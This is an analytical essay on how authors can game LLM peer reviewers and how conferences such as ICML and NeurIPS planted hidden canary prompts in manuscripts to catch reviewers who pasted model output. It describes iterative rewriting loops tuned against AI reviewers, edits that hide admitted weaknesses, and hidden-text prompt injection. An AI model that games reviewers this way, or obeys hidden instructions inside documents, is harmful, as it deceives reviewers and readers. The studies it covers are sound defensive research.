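In *Gaming AI-Assisted Peer Reviews Poses New Risks to the Scientific Community*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) changed only the abstract, which made up about 3.5% of the paper's text. A model wrote several new versions of the abstract, an AI reviewer scored the paper with each one, and the highest-scoring version became the starting point for the next round. Five rounds took about five minutes and cost about a dollar per paper.

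One study tested three strategies: keeping the meaning the same, writing a new abstract from a summary of the paper, and exaggerating the contribution. Writing a new abstract worked best. With the best strategy chosen for each paper, the attempts succeeded for about 38% of 80 rejected conference papers. Among the successes, the average rating rose by 1.31 points out of 10 when Gemini 3 Flash was the reviewer and by 0.88 when it was GPT-5.4 Mini. The papers that the models had rated lowest were the easiest to improve, with a success rate above 50%.

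The method worked less well on 20 medical papers from *Nature Communications*, succeeding on four with Gemini and one with GPT-5.4 Mini. Those papers are about twice as long, so the abstract is a smaller part of what the model reads.

#### Revising again and again

Yang, Sha and colleagues (2026), in *No Hidden Prompts Needed!*, report the largest effect. They divided each of more than 500 recent preprints into three zones. Their program could rewrite the abstract, introduction, related work, discussion and conclusion. It could rephrase the description of the methods and the analysis of the results without changing the facts. It could not change the data, tables, figures, equations or proofs.

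The program worked in a loop of up to eight rounds:

1. It collected three AI reviews of the current version and listed the complaints they had in common.
2. It chose edits to answer those complaints from a list of more than 20 types.
3. It made the edits and collected three new reviews.
4. It kept the new version only if the reviews had become more favourable overall.

Scores rose by an average of 1.21 points out of 10, and 75.1% of the papers gained at least one point. Random variation explains little of the gain, because repeated reviews of the same version differed by only 0.1 to 0.3 points. But most papers still did not score high. With Claude Sonnet 4 as the reviewer, for example, the average rose from 3.80 to 5.27, on a scale where 5 is just below the acceptance threshold and 6 is just above it. Papers with a concrete gap in their experiments tended to stop improving between 5.0 and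 5.5.

The edits added praise more reliably than they removed criticism. The reviews became more positive about a paper's strengths in 86% of rounds, but harsher about its weaknesses in 32%. Repositioning the paper against earlier work also worked better than polishing its prose. The program kept 49% of the repositioned versions and 28% of the polished ones.

An author could raise a paper's score this way without knowing which model will review it. The edited papers gained an average of 0.88 points when a different model reviewed them, compared with 1.42 from the model they were tuned to. In the worst case, papers tuned to GPT-5-mini gained only 0.13 points from Claude Sonnet 4.5.

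#### Which wording matters

These experiments changed many things at once. *How Can Rhetoric Reward-Hack AI Reviewers?* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) varied aspects of the writing separately. Two models rewrote each of 120 ICLR 2026 submissions, changing one aspect at a time in opposite directions, such as making claims of novelty bolder in one version and more cautious in another. With some further rewrites, this produced 4,200 manuscripts for five AI reviewers, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.

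| Aspect of the writing | Average change, bolder version | Average change, more cautious or plainer version |
|---|---|---|
| Emphasis on the evidence | +0.29 | −0.30 |
| Claims of novelty | +0.19 | −0.35 |
| Breadth of the claims | +0.14 | −0.29 |
| Complexity of the language | +0.02 | +0.01 |

Fancy vocabulary made no difference to the scores. Cautious claims about novelty and breadth lowered scores more than bold claims raised them, which hurts authors who describe their work modestly and aren't trying to game the review. Instructing the models not to reward presentation unless it changed their scientific assessment lowered the average score by 1.36 points but did not make them less sensitive to wording.

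Rewriting sometimes had little effect or lowered scores. Scores rose by an average of 0.38 when Claude Opus 4.8 changed all six aspects at once, but by only 0.03 when GPT-5.5 did. Claude Sonnet 5 scored GPT-5.5's versions lower than the originals. Low scores tended to rise after rewriting and high scores tended to fall, partly by chance. The comparison between bold and cautious versions of the same paper is more reliable because it avoids this problem.

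#### A test with a control

In *Review Arcade*, Hatzel, Steindl and Strich (2026) had an open model, Qwen3.6-35B, review 984 submissions to a reviewing system for language-processing research and edit them over ten rounds. When they allowed only cosmetic edits, 36% of the papers ended with a higher score and 22% with a lower one. As a control for chance, they had the same model review the unedited papers again, and 27% scored higher and 28% lower.

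The edits helped only slightly. A version of the prompt from Baumann and colleagues without the instructions that might lead to deeper changes had no clear effect.

In another condition, Hatzel and colleagues allowed the model to do anything that would get the paper accepted, including making up evidence. Scores rose for 36% of the papers, the same share as with cosmetic edits, and fell for 28%. This seems to contradict BadScientist, but there GPT-5 invented whole studies, whose parts could fit together, whereas an invention added to an existing paper may clash with the rest. Hatzel and colleagues suggest this explanation, and also that safety training made their model less likely to fabricate. It mostly added details about methods, although it was allowed to invent results.

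### What counts as success

The success rates of 38%, 75% and 36% look like measurements of the same thing, but each group defined success differently.

| Study | What changed | Definition of success | Success rate | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baumann and colleagues | Whole paper, one rewrite | None, only the average change | None | 0.45, all papers |
| Li, Zhang and colleagues | Abstract only | A statistically significant rise over eight reviews | About 38% | 0.88 or 1.31, successes only |
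| Yang and colleagues | Everything except the evidence | A rise of at least one point | 75.1% | 1.21, all papers |
| Hatzel and colleagues | Cosmetic edits throughout | Any rise | 36%, against 27% without edits | Small, on a five-point scale |

The gains of 1.31 and 1.21 are the closest in size but the least comparable, because 1.31 averages only the 38% of papers for which the method worked. Counting the failures as zero gain lowers that average to about half a point (0.38 × 1.31 ≈ 0.50), close to what Baumann and colleagues got from a single rewrite.

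Some definitions of success are also easier to meet by luck than others. Li, Zhang and colleagues counted a paper as a success if any of three strategies passed a test that a useless strategy would pass up to 5% of the time, so up to about 14% of papers could succeed by chance (1 − 0.95³). They also report that more than 60% of papers improved when any rise in score counts, but the control in *Review Arcade* shows that this means little. A gain of at least one point is much harder to get by luck when reviews vary as little as they did for Yang and colleagues.

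Yang and colleagues compared several methods on the same papers, using the same definition of success. With Claude Sonnet 4 as the reviewer, their own method succeeded on 87% of the papers, compared with 37% for an earlier method that changed only the abstract and 30% for a single rewrite in the style of Baumann and colleagues. Gaming therefore seems to work mainly for authors who revise repeatedly and change the whole framing of the paper.

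### Where editing ends and gaming begins

Good authors also rewrite their abstracts, list their contributions and explain how their work differs from earlier work, and supervisors tell students to do the same. Using feedback from a model doesn't make these revisions gaming either, since ICML offered authors an AI tool in 2026 that commented on their papers before the deadline.

For comparison, Yang and colleagues tested an agent that repeatedly revised each paper with common edits, such as a clearer list of contributions, but was not designed to exploit the reviewer. It achieved more than half of the full method's gain. An author who kept asking a model for comments and acting on them might get a similar result without meaning to game the review.

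Yang and colleagues conclude that there is no clean line between clarifying and misleading edits, because the same edit can do either. They think the difference depends on whether the framing matches the science, which nobody can judge from the text alone. I think this is right about emphasis, but some cases are clearer than they suggest. Their list of presentation edits includes toning down exaggerated claims, which makes a paper more honest. It also includes deleting admissions that the experiments fall short, and adding minor limitations to distract the reviewer from serious ones. Those edits hide information readers need, so they are deceptive even if every remaining sentence is true.

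One of their examples falls in between. A reviewer had complained that a paper did not compare its method with others based on information theory. The program added a paragraph explaining that one such comparison would be impractical, and the next review was milder. The same paragraph would have been a useful addition if the authors had considered the comparison and rejected it for that reason, but they had never made the comparison, and the program wrote the reason afterwards.

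Yang and colleagues also checked whether their edits had changed the science. Three people compared 30 pairs of original and edited papers without knowing which was which, and judged that the content was preserved in 20. By this measure, a third of the edits went beyond presentation. They also rated how well each part was preserved, and gave the experimental setup 1.93 out of 2 but the conclusions and main claims only 0.97. Yang and colleagues take this as a sign that only the framing had changed, but conclusions are part of a paper's scientific content, and claiming more on the same evidence makes a paper worse.

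No venue has a rule that would catch most of this. Baumann and colleagues point out that an author can launder a paper and openly acknowledge using AI to improve the writing. But if the rewriting model adds unsupported interpretations and authors don't remove them, they break the rule that they are responsible for everything in their paper.

### Whether clearer papers deserve higher scores

An obvious objection to all these studies is that the edited papers may be better. Reviewers are supposed to value clear writing, and ICLR's form has a separate score for presentation. A reviewer who understands a paper's contribution only after a clearer explanation should raise the score. LLM-REVal partly supports this objection, since some of its revisions fixed real problems.

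Yang and colleagues reply that the reviewers rewarded more than clarity. In the example they examine most closely, a reviewer gave a paper 3 out of 10 and complained that it used only two datasets. The edited version described the same two datasets as "complementary data regimes". The reviewer then repeated that phrase as a strength, softened the complaint and gave the paper 6. The contribution score also rose, although the edited version contributed nothing new. The reviewer seems to have adopted the paper's description of itself instead of judging the work.

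This is only one example, chosen by Li, Zhang and colleagues, but they found the same pattern on average. When a new abstract succeeded, the scores for soundness and contribution rose more than the score for presentation. A new abstract adds no experiments, so it can hardly make a study sounder. They also found no improvement in the fluency of the new abstracts, but this is weak evidence because their measure only shows how predictable the words are to an old language model, and predictable text can be unclear.

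Baumann and colleagues instead reply that laundering is fully automatic, aims at the reviewer's preferences and makes papers more alike. They found that the similarity of the papers' abstracts and introductions rose by 6.5% after rewriting. Growing similarity is a reasonable worry about scientific writing, but it doesn't answer the objection, since a paper can become both more conventional and clearer.

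The objection probably explains part of the gain in every study. But a careful statement of what an experiment shows is at least as clear as a bold one, so the objection can't explain why cautious wording lowers the score of a paper with the same results, as it did for Li, Wang and colleagues.

### Human reviewers and good presentation

If human reviewers reward the same edits, then using presentation to game peer review is an old problem that AI reviewers have only made easier. The hoaxes suggest that people are vulnerable too, but they show only that editors and reviewers let bad content through. They don't show that reviewers give the same content a higher score when it is better presented.

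Baumann and colleagues accept that human reviewers are biased and inconsistent. They cite a NeurIPS experiment in which other reviewers would have rejected about half of the accepted papers. They defend human review because people's errors partly cancel out, whereas models share theirs. Inconsistency also makes human reviewers harder to game, because a half-point advantage would often be smaller than the differences between reviewers.

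The missing experiment is to have human reviewers score both the original and the edited papers, with each reviewer seeing only one version of a given paper. Hatzel and colleagues call for such a study. Li, Zhang and colleagues instead assume that experts would rate both versions about the same. If they are right, the gains in these studies measure a weakness of the models. If people's scores rise as much as the models' do, the gains measure the value of good presentation to any reader.

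## Hidden prompts used to catch reviewers

Authors can game an AI reviewer only if a model reads their paper, and some conferences forbid reviewers to give manuscripts to one. The ban is hard to enforce because reviewers seldom admit to breaking it, and AI-text detectors often can't tell a review that a model wrote from one that it only polished. Some organisers therefore hide prompts in manuscripts before sending them out, as authors do when they try to manipulate AI reviewers. The prompt tells any LLM reading the file to put certain wording, called a canary phrase, into its review. If the phrase appears in the finished review, a model has very probably read the manuscript and written some of the text.

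### Drawing the phrase at random

A human reviewer might use the chosen wording by chance, and the organisers would then accuse an honest person. Choosing a phrase that was rare in past reviews doesn't solve this, because a reviewer who likes the phrase would match it every time. People's vocabulary also changes, partly because they now read so much LLM text, so a rare phrase may become common.

Rao, Kumar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting LLM-generated peer reviews*, solve the problem by drawing the phrase at random from a long list. They tested three kinds of list on ICLR 2024 submissions, with the prompt in white text at the end of the PDF. Four models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic wrote the reviews. They also had LLMs paraphrase some of the reviews, as a cautious reviewer might, and checked whether the phrase was still there.

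| Kind of phrase | Phrases on the list | Reviews that contained the phrase | Paraphrased reviews that kept it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A set opening, such as "This paper explores the key aspect" | 1,200 | 80–96% | 0% |
| A rare technical term in quotation marks | 1,000 | 45–95% | 81–95% |
| An invented citation, such as "Smith et al. (2019)" | 109,989 | 95–100% | 94–100% |

The ranges show the differences between models. A reviewer could also ask the model whether the paper contained hidden instructions, but GPT-4o rarely detected them. When it did, it sometimes still included the phrase in the review it wrote next.

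The random draw makes it possible to calculate the risk of a false accusation. Suppose someone writes a review without an LLM, and it happens to contain v of the W phrases on the list. The organisers drew the paper's phrase without knowing what the reviewer would write, so the chance that they drew one of those v phrases is v/W. Adding up these chances for all the reviews gives the expected number of false matches. The chance of even one false match, which statisticians call the family-wise error rate, can't be higher than that sum:

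```
chance of at least one false match ≤ (v₁ + v₂ + v₃ + …) / W
```

Rao and colleagues counted how often their phrases occurred in 10,022 reviews for ICLR 2021, all from before ChatGPT. The average review contained 4.564 of the technical terms but only 0.032 of the citations, which gives these expected numbers of false matches:

```
technical terms:  10,022 × 4.564 / 1,000   ≈ 46
citations:        10,022 × 0.032 / 109,989 ≈ 0.003
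```

With technical terms, the organisers would accuse about 46 honest reviewers. With citations, they would most likely accuse nobody.

If the sum is higher than the risk the organisers will tolerate, they exclude the reviews and phrases that produce the most matches until the sum is low enough. They must do this before they look up which phrase belongs to which paper, because otherwise they could choose the exclusions to suit the result. They then cannot catch anyone through the excluded reviews and phrases.

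The Bonferroni correction, the usual correction for running many tests, would not work here. It divides the tolerated risk equally among the reviews, so with a total risk of 5% and about 10,000 reviews, each review may carry a risk of 1 in 200,000. But a review that contains a single citation from the list already has a 1 in 109,989 chance of a false match, which is above that limit, so the test could never flag anything. Rao and colleagues instead add up the risk across all the reviews. Most human reviews contain no listed citation and carry no risk, so the few that do can each carry a larger share of the total.

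They then mixed 100 machine-written reviews containing canary phrases into the ICLR 2021 reviews and into 28,028 reviews from ICLR 2024. With invented citations and a 1% limit on the risk of any false match, they caught all 100 in both years and flagged none of the real reviews. With technical terms and the same limit, they caught none. A longer list therefore helps detection more than cleverly chosen words do.

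The calculation doesn't cover a reviewer who finds the prompt and quotes it in the review to complain about it, so a person still has to read every flagged review.

### The rule at ICML 2026

ICML 2026 used a version of this method to enforce the stricter of its two policies, which banned LLMs altogether. Its scientific integrity chair was Nihar Shah, one of Rao's co-authors. The permissive policy allowed limited help. Reviewers could upload papers only to tools that didn't train on them, and could not ask for a summary, a list of strengths and weaknesses, or questions for the authors.

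Authors required the strict policy for 7,041 papers (29.4%), so any of them who also reviewed had to be willing to follow it. Half of the reviewers said they would accept either policy, 33.9% preferred the permissive one and 16.2% the strict one. ICML warned that it might reject the papers of reviewers who broke their policy.

The organisers reported the results in March 2026. Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues (2026), in *On Violations of LLM Review Policies*, stress that nobody who strongly preferred the permissive policy had to follow the strict one. Kim and colleagues mention a small exception, in which 486 reviewers whom area chairs invited during the reviewing period had to work under the ban. Almost everyone else under the ban had asked for it or said they didn't mind.

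### Two phrases out of 170,000

The organisers compiled a dictionary of 170,000 phrases and drew two for each paper. They flagged a review only if it contained both. In tests shortly before the submission deadline, most models followed the hidden instructions more than 80% of the time.

Requiring two phrases makes an accidental match extremely unlikely. If a human review happens to contain exactly two phrases from the dictionary, the chance that they are the paper's pair is one divided by the number of possible pairs. For roughly 80,000 such reviews, about as many as ICML had in total, the expected number of false matches is still tiny:

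```
possible pairs:   170,000 × 169,999 / 2 ≈ 14.4 billion
one review:       1 in 14.4 billion
80,000 reviews:   80,000 / 14.4 billion ≈ 0.0000055, or about 1 in 180,000
```

Agarwal and colleagues put the chance of even one false match among the reviews under the ban at 1 in 10,000. Their figure is probably higher than one based on a single pair of phrases per review because an ordinary review contains more than two phrases from such a long dictionary. If each of the roughly 53,000 reviews under the ban contained eight, which make 28 pairs (8 × 7 / 2), the chance would be almost exactly 1 in 10,000. By either calculation, coincidence is not a plausible explanation for a single flagged review, let alone hundreds.

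The organisers flagged 795 reviews by 506 reviewers and checked each one by hand, mainly to make sure the reviewer wasn't just pointing out the hidden prompt. They deleted all 795. They also expelled 51 reviewers who had used an LLM in more than half of their reviews, and deleted the rest of their reviews.

The harshest penalty fell on reciprocal reviewers, authors who have to review because they submitted a paper. ICML desk-rejected 497 papers, about 2% of all submissions, which belonged to 398 reciprocal reviewers. The organisers' post first put the number of reviewers at 506, but they corrected it on 26 March because the other 108 flagged reviewers were not reciprocal reviewers for any active submission. The rejections were unrelated to the papers' quality, and some of the papers already had a full set of reviews. The rejections also affected co-authors who may not have known how their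 colleague reviewed.

### How much the trap missed

The 795 reviews are a minimum. Agarwal and colleagues say that the method may catch only the most careless reviewers, who upload the PDF and paste the model's answer into the form. It doesn't catch reviewers who ask a model questions and then write the review themselves, have it polish their own text, or notice the odd phrase and delete it. It also fails when the model doesn't follow the hidden prompt. The method was public for almost the entire reviewing period, so anyone who wanted to avoid it could have.

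According to the organisers' post, the 795 reviews were about 1% of all reviews, but that total includes reviews for which ICML allowed some LLM use. Kim and colleagues later reported that about 53,000 reviews came from reviewers under the ban, which puts the share that broke it at 1.5%.

The share caught is higher among reviewers than among reviews. About 63% of reviewers, or roughly 11,000 people, worked under the ban, and ICML caught 506 of them, or 4.6%. In the anonymous survey after the review process, 22.5% admitted using an LLM, even though ICML had excluded the reviewers it had caught. The hidden prompts therefore missed most of the rule-breaking. If models failed to follow the prompt a fifth of the time, the true number of pasted reviews would be about 1,000 instead of 795, which explains little of the gap. Most of the other rule-breakers probably used LLMs in ways that leave no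 canary phrase.

The same test flagged 2.9% of about 34,000 reviews under the permissive policy, though ICML took no action on them. The difference doesn't prove that the ban halved pasting, because reviewers who like using LLMs tended to choose the permissive policy. Better evidence comes from the randomised part of the study, in which Kim and colleagues assigned 1,920 reviewers who had accepted either policy to one of the two. The ban reduced LLM use but fell far short of stopping it. Pangram's detector classed 48.2% of a sample of reviews from the strict group as human-written, against 35.4% from the permissive group.

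The ban also made no visible difference to which papers ICML accepted. Kim and colleagues moved 1,686 randomly chosen papers from the permissive policy to the strict one. ICML accepted 27.0% of these and 26.5% of the papers that stayed, and their average scores were almost identical (3.31 and 3.32 out of 6). Since many reviewers ignored the ban and some of the papers that stayed also had reviewers under it, the experiment can't show what full compliance would do. But it suggests that the best reason to enforce the ban is to keep the promise to authors who didn't want a model to read their work, not to improve decisions.

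### The dispute at NeurIPS

The NeurIPS (2026) handbook describes a planned experiment in which each reviewer may use an LLM provided by the conference for some papers but no LLM for others. Reviewers may not use any other LLM, and they confirm on the review form that they have followed the policy.

The organisers also hid prompts in the papers. According to The Transmitter's *Scientists decry conference’s use of hidden prompts to snare AI peer reviewers* (2026), the prompts told the model to include ordinary wording in its review, such as "The claims of the paper" or a remark that the work addresses "the central challenge". Reviewers soon found the prompts and complained on social media.

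Sören Auer, a computer scientist at Leibniz University Hannover, had eight papers to review. He sometimes converts PDFs to Word documents, which can make hidden text visible. When he saw a hidden prompt in the first paper, he assumed the authors were trying to cheat and rejected the paper. He changed his mind after finding a prompt in a second paper and reading a discussion on Reddit. He thinks other reviewers may have rejected papers for the same reason without discovering their mistake.

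His first reaction was reasonable, because NeurIPS strictly forbids authors to hide prompts and reviewers can't easily tell whose prompt they have found. The organisers told reviewers who wrote to them not to penalise the papers, but this doesn't help authors whose reviewers never asked. Warning all reviewers that the organisers might have planted prompts would have protected those authors. It would also have tipped off some rule-breakers, but ICML caught 506 reviewers even though its method was already public.

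More broadly, Auer objects that such a trap "presumes bad faith" and damages the trust that peer review depends on. He would rather discuss how to use AI than prohibit it. Sara Atito, an AI researcher at the University of Surrey, calls hidden prompts a "poor mechanism" that may stop some bad reviews but doesn't address peer review's bigger problems. She thinks reviewers get too much of the blame because they are the most visible part of the process.

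Shah replied that hidden prompts are "viable and feasible", and that researchers had shown "overwhelming support" for them at ICML because they were tired of colleagues who pasted in AI-generated reviews without making any effort. He is not a neutral judge, since he helped invent the method and ran it at ICML. Several respondents to the ICML survey also praised it, but they considered it "already obsolete" because reviewers and newer models could get around it.

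The objection about trust is weaker at ICML than it sounds, because authors who insisted on the strict policy were also trusting their reviewers, and hundreds of those reviewers broke the agreement. A check protects that trust more than it damages it if it doesn't wrongly flag honest reviewers, but the information about NeurIPS is less reassuring on this point. Atito found the same prompt in all four papers she reviewed and in the reviewers' copy of her own. If the phrases were also the same in every paper, NeurIPS gave up the random draw that Rao and colleagues' guarantee depends on, and a reviewer who likes to write "the claims of the paper" could match repeatedly. Atito may have meant only that the instructions looked alike, and Shah says he shared his method with the NeurIPS team. The organisers declined to discuss the details because that would make the prompts less effective.

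Canary phrases may also stop working as developers train models to ignore instructions inside documents. These phrases depend on the same weakness as the prompts that authors hide to get praise, so this training will make those prompts less effective, but organisers will also catch fewer reviewers.

### A hoax with the organisers' consent

Like Bohannon's cancer paper, a canary phrase is a deception that tests reviewers without their knowledge. But the organisers run the test themselves, the research in the manuscripts is genuine, and nothing false enters the literature. The reviewers had also agreed to the rule and knew the penalty, whereas the editors who received hoaxes had agreed to nothing. The reviewers had not agreed to the trap itself, since ICML's policy did not include how the organisers would find rule-breakers.

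The canary phrases also avoid two weaknesses of the hoaxes as evidence. Hoaxers chose their targets, and the public mostly heard about the successes, while ICML tested every reviewer under the ban and published the total. A hoax acceptance can have several causes, while two matching phrases have only one likely explanation. The matching phrases show that an LLM's text ended up in the review, but not whether the review was good, and Agarwal and colleagues explicitly do not judge review quality. A flagged reviewer may have read the paper carefully and agreed with everything the model wrote.

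### What reviewers do when nobody is watching

Reviewers in a laboratory study know that researchers will look at their work, and survey respondents can leave out whatever embarrasses them. ICML instead observed reviewers doing their ordinary work, with their own papers at stake. Nearly one in twenty of those who had accepted a ban on LLM use still pasted in a model's text, without removing the two phrases that ICML had used a hidden prompt to insert.

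The counts also suggest that few of the 506 flagged reviewers used a model for all their reviews. Reviewers under the ban wrote about five reviews each. If someone pasted all five from a model that obeyed the prompt 80% of the time, ICML would have flagged four on average, but the flagged reviewers averaged only 1.6. Some may have edited the phrases out of their other reviews without knowing their purpose. More likely, most used a model for only one or two papers, perhaps because they ran out of time or didn't know the subject. In the survey, reviewers who admitted questionable use often blamed the workload.

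The flagged reviews are also the best evidence so far that hidden text in a manuscript can influence real reviews. Experiments with authors' prompts can show that a model obeys them, but not that a reviewer will upload the file and submit the result. At ICML, reviewers submitted text that followed the hidden instructions at least 795 times under the ban and nearly 1,000 times under the permissive policy. If a paper has four reviews and each has a 1.5% chance of containing the hidden prompt's wording, the chance that at least one does is about 6% (1 − 0.985⁴). At the permissive policy's rate of 2.9%, it is about 11%. An author's request for praise would get into reviews the same way, although a reviewer who skims the text before submitting it is more likely to notice a wrong verdict than an odd phrase.

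## Which safeguards still work

ICML's trap will catch fewer reviewers as developers train models to ignore hidden instructions. Other safeguards in peer review depend on conditions of their own, which three questions bring out:

1. Does the safeguard depend on the fake being badly written? LLMs have made fluent writing almost free, so a check that relies on clumsy text catches less every year.
2. Does it depend on the reviewer being human? Some safeguards stop working when a model reads the manuscript.
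3. What does it cost honest authors? They may pay in time, in a rejected paper or in a false accusation.

| Safeguard | Needs a badly written fake? | Needs a human reviewer? | Cost to honest authors | Tried? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signature detectors | Yes | No | Low for SCIgen, high for AI text in general | In wide use |
| Reference checks | Needs a careless author | No | Low, if a person confirms each flag | In use |
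| Image checks | Needs reused or altered images | No | Low | In use |
| Required data and code | No | No, but someone must open the files | High where data are private | In use at some venues |
| Study registration | No | No | Planning and paperwork | Standard for clinical trials |
| Identity checks | No | No | Delay for authors without an institution | In use |
| Public comment after publication | No | No, but it needs expert readers | Unfounded accusations | In use |
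| Author interviews and videos | No | No | High, especially for non-native speakers | First trials in 2026 |
| Comparing stored and visible text | No | No | Almost none | Only in parts |
| Blocking acceptance while a concern is open | No | No | Delay, if false alarms are common | For invented references |
| Mixing models with human reviewers | No | Yes, for some of the reviews | Low | With one model |
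| A named human who decides | No | Yes, as editor | None | Normal practice |
| Regular tests with planted fakes | No | No | Reviewers' time | One-off tests only |

### Checks on the content

Signature detectors are still worth using, because cheats keep submitting old kinds of fake papers and the software costs little to run. But the detectors find nothing in a paper that a current LLM wrote in standard terms.

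Reference checks have remained more effective. They exposed the paper that Skuse made with chatbots for *IEEE Access*, and ICLR desk-rejected papers that failed them. *AI시대 연구자의 기본 자세* (정, 2026) describes South Korea's first retraction over sources that an AI had invented. The paper, on China's space sector, had appeared in an indexed journal, and the government had funded the research with nearly 900 million won. But an author can run the same checks before submitting, and Skuse's second manuscript contained no invented references. These checks therefore catch negligence more reliably than fraud.

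Image checks have a similar limit. In 2016 the microbiologist Elisabeth Bik and two colleagues reported inappropriate image duplication in 3.8% of the 20,621 biomedical papers they had checked. Software now does much of this searching. It can find a reused image, but an AI-generated one has no original to match.

#### Data and code

The best evidence for requiring data comes from the journal *Anaesthesia*. John Carlisle, one of its editors, examined 526 clinical trials submitted between 2017 and 2020. For 153 of them he had a spreadsheet with a row for each patient, and he judged that 44% of these contained false data. For the other 373 he had only the summary in the manuscript, and he found false data in 2%. Part of the gap arose because the journal was more likely to request spreadsheets where it already had doubts. But the spreadsheets also contained evidence that averages conceal, such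 as copied and pasted blocks of rows.

Requiring data may become a stronger safeguard with AI reviewers, which could run Carlisle's tests in seconds. Fakes will also improve, because an LLM can write a program that generates thousands of plausible patients without repeating a row. Even so, the requirement makes fraud more laborious and leaves a file that investigators can re-examine later.

Rerunning the code is a stricter test in fields where the experiment is a computation. To pass this test, a fabricated paper like those in BadScientist would need a program that produced the claimed improvement, and writing one is often as hard as doing the research. However, reruns can be expensive, and many hospitals and companies can't release their data.

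#### Registration

Authors who register a study publish their plan, with dates and a method of analysis, before they collect the data. This mainly prevents p-hacking, or trying different analyses until one gives a statistically significant result. In 2021, Anne Scheel and two colleagues found that 96% of ordinary psychology papers supported their first hypothesis, compared with 44% of those whose journals had accepted the plan in advance.

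Registration has a weaker record against fabricated studies, because a fraudster can register a trial that doesn't exist. But the fraudster has to do so early and name a hospital that anyone can call to check. TMLR's *Towards More Ambitious and Responsible Research* (2026) now recommends registration for studies with human participants.

#### Identity checks and public comment

A proper identity check would probably have caught Bohannon's invented biologists, the grievance studies team's pseudonyms, and the fictitious reviewers who led Springer to retract 107 papers from the journal *Tumor Biology* in 2017. But paper mill customers would pass, because they are real people with real university addresses.

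These checks burden honest authors outside universities the most. FAccT, a conference on fairness and accountability in computing, handles submissions through the OpenReview platform. Jacobs, Gama and colleagues (2026) warn in *Preparing for FAccT 2027* that the platform may need a couple of weeks to verify the profiles of authors without an institution.

Readers have exposed many of the fakes that reviewers let through. An outside whistleblower found IOP's generated papers, critics on social media caught the dog-park hoax, and Nick Brown found a hidden prompt in a preprint. Public comment doesn't depend on the text being clumsy or on how the venue reviewed it. But it is slow. *Cureus* took sixteen months to retract its paper citing the invented eye disease. Commenters also rarely look at papers that nobody cites, and a careful paper mill would want its papers to go uncited.

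### Interviews with authors

TMLR tried a much more direct approach in August 2026. Co-editor-in-chief Nihar Shah, who also worked on ICML's canary phrases, was on duty from the 14th to the 28th. He informally picked ten submissions due for desk rejection and invited their authors to discuss them first. He described the trial on the journal's blog on 16 September, and a Chinese press report, 机器之心's *AI代写论文露馅？* (2026), gives the details.

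One paper was withdrawn as soon as the invitation arrived. One author was too busy to talk, and another made an appointment but did not turn up. Shah met the remaining seven papers' authors, who included undergraduates, doctoral students, academic staff and independent researchers. He asked basic questions about the problem, the notation and the claimed results, then more detailed ones about particular formulas, theorems and experimental choices.

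Interviewees could answer every question about only one of the seven papers. For three others, they could explain the general idea but struggled with technical details. The remaining three papers each had a single author, who could not answer even the basic questions. Two of these authors seemed to understand almost nothing in their papers, and the third could not find where the paper supported several key results in its abstract. Another interviewee, explaining their data analysis, unintentionally gave Shah a complete description of p-hacking.

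After the meetings, two of the authors who had failed the basic questions sent written answers. Pangram's detector classified both sets of answers as 100% AI. Shah did not object to AI as such, and had used an LLM himself to help understand the papers.

TMLR rejected all ten papers. Only one paper's authors had answered every question, and they admitted a serious error in one of its main conclusions. TMLR let them resubmit it after correcting the error and barred resubmission of the other nine.

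The ten papers were all chosen from rejected submissions, so they are weak evidence about ordinary ones, but they show that the desk rejections were sound. The seven conversations may make the group look better than it was, because authors who know their paper least have the most reason to withdraw or stay away.

The trial also shows the limits of interviews. An author can understand a paper thoroughly and still be wrong, and someone who invented a whole study would know it very well. Interviews are good at catching people who put their names to text they haven't read, such as a paper mill's customers, no matter how well the paper is written or who wrote the reviews.

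#### An automated interview

Shah spent 20 to 25 hours on eight papers, or nearly three hours each. Interviewing authors about all 24,661 submissions to ICML 2026 at that rate would take about 70,000 hours.

He and three colleagues have therefore developed an automated test called greCAPTCHA. Authors submit the paper with a statement of what each contributed, and a program writes questions that they answer under supervision. For some questions, they pick out the paper's actual figures from several altered versions. For others, they justify a design choice the paper doesn't explain, explain background it takes for granted, or name conditions under which the method would fail.

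Shah and his colleagues asked 31 researchers questions about their own paper and about an unfamiliar one. A randomly chosen score on a researcher's own paper was higher than a randomly chosen score on an unfamiliar paper about 90% of the time. The multiple-choice questions did almost nothing to distinguish the two, because people could search the PDF for the answers. One participant had an AI explain the whole unfamiliar paper beforehand and still scored 1.3 on it, compared with 51 on their own.

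The test's lowest error rate was about 20%, so it could misjudge one genuine author in five. Participants said they couldn't tell how detailed an answer had to be. One objected that the marking scheme had rejected his answer about something he had designed himself. Others said a co-author had done the part they were asked about, and some worried that the test also measured typing speed and fluency in English, which is unfair to non-native speakers and disabled researchers.

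The effect of a 20% error rate depends on who takes the test. Suppose 1,000 authors take it, and it gives the wrong result for 20% of those who understand their papers and 20% of those who don't.

| Authors who can't explain their paper | Correctly failed | Wrongly failed | Share of failures that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 of 1,000 | 80 | 180 | 69% |
| 500 of 1,000 | 400 | 100 | 20% |

Testing everyone would therefore mostly punish honest authors. From January 2027, TMLR will send only some submissions to greCAPTCHA at the desk-rejection stage, and their authors must take the interview to reach full review. This is better than testing everyone if the editors choose well. Even then, a low score should lead to a conversation with an editor, since one wrong failure in five is far too many for automatic rejection. Shah is an editor of the journal and an inventor of the test, which is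 another reason to want outside figures on how it performs.

### Videos and public submissions at STOC

The Symposium on Theory of Computing (STOC), a leading conference in theoretical computer science, adopted a different set of rules for 2027. STOC's organisers explain that AI tools let people produce papers on important open problems without understanding them. They expected a flood of submissions, more mediocre papers, and speakers who couldn't answer questions about their own results. After what they call intense debates, the 99 members of the programme committee voted for these rules, among others:

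- Nobody may be an author of more than five submissions.
- Submissions carry their authors' names, and every author must be human.
- Authors must post the paper on arXiv before the deadline, in a version identical to the submission.
- An author must record a talk of 20 to 30 minutes about the paper, and must be visible in it.
- Authors and reviewers may use LLMs if they disclose substantial use.

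STOC's video instructions let authors use AI to prepare slides or edit the recording, but an AI may not give the talk. The organisers treat a paper without a video as withdrawn. Reviewers don't have to watch, but they may reject a paper solely because the talk is poor.

A recorded talk is a weaker test than a live interview because nobody can ask follow-up questions. The two authors who failed Shah's basic questions and then sent him machine-written answers show that it is easier to look competent with time to prepare. A speaker could read out a model-written script, although doing so for twenty minutes in front of experts would take some confidence.

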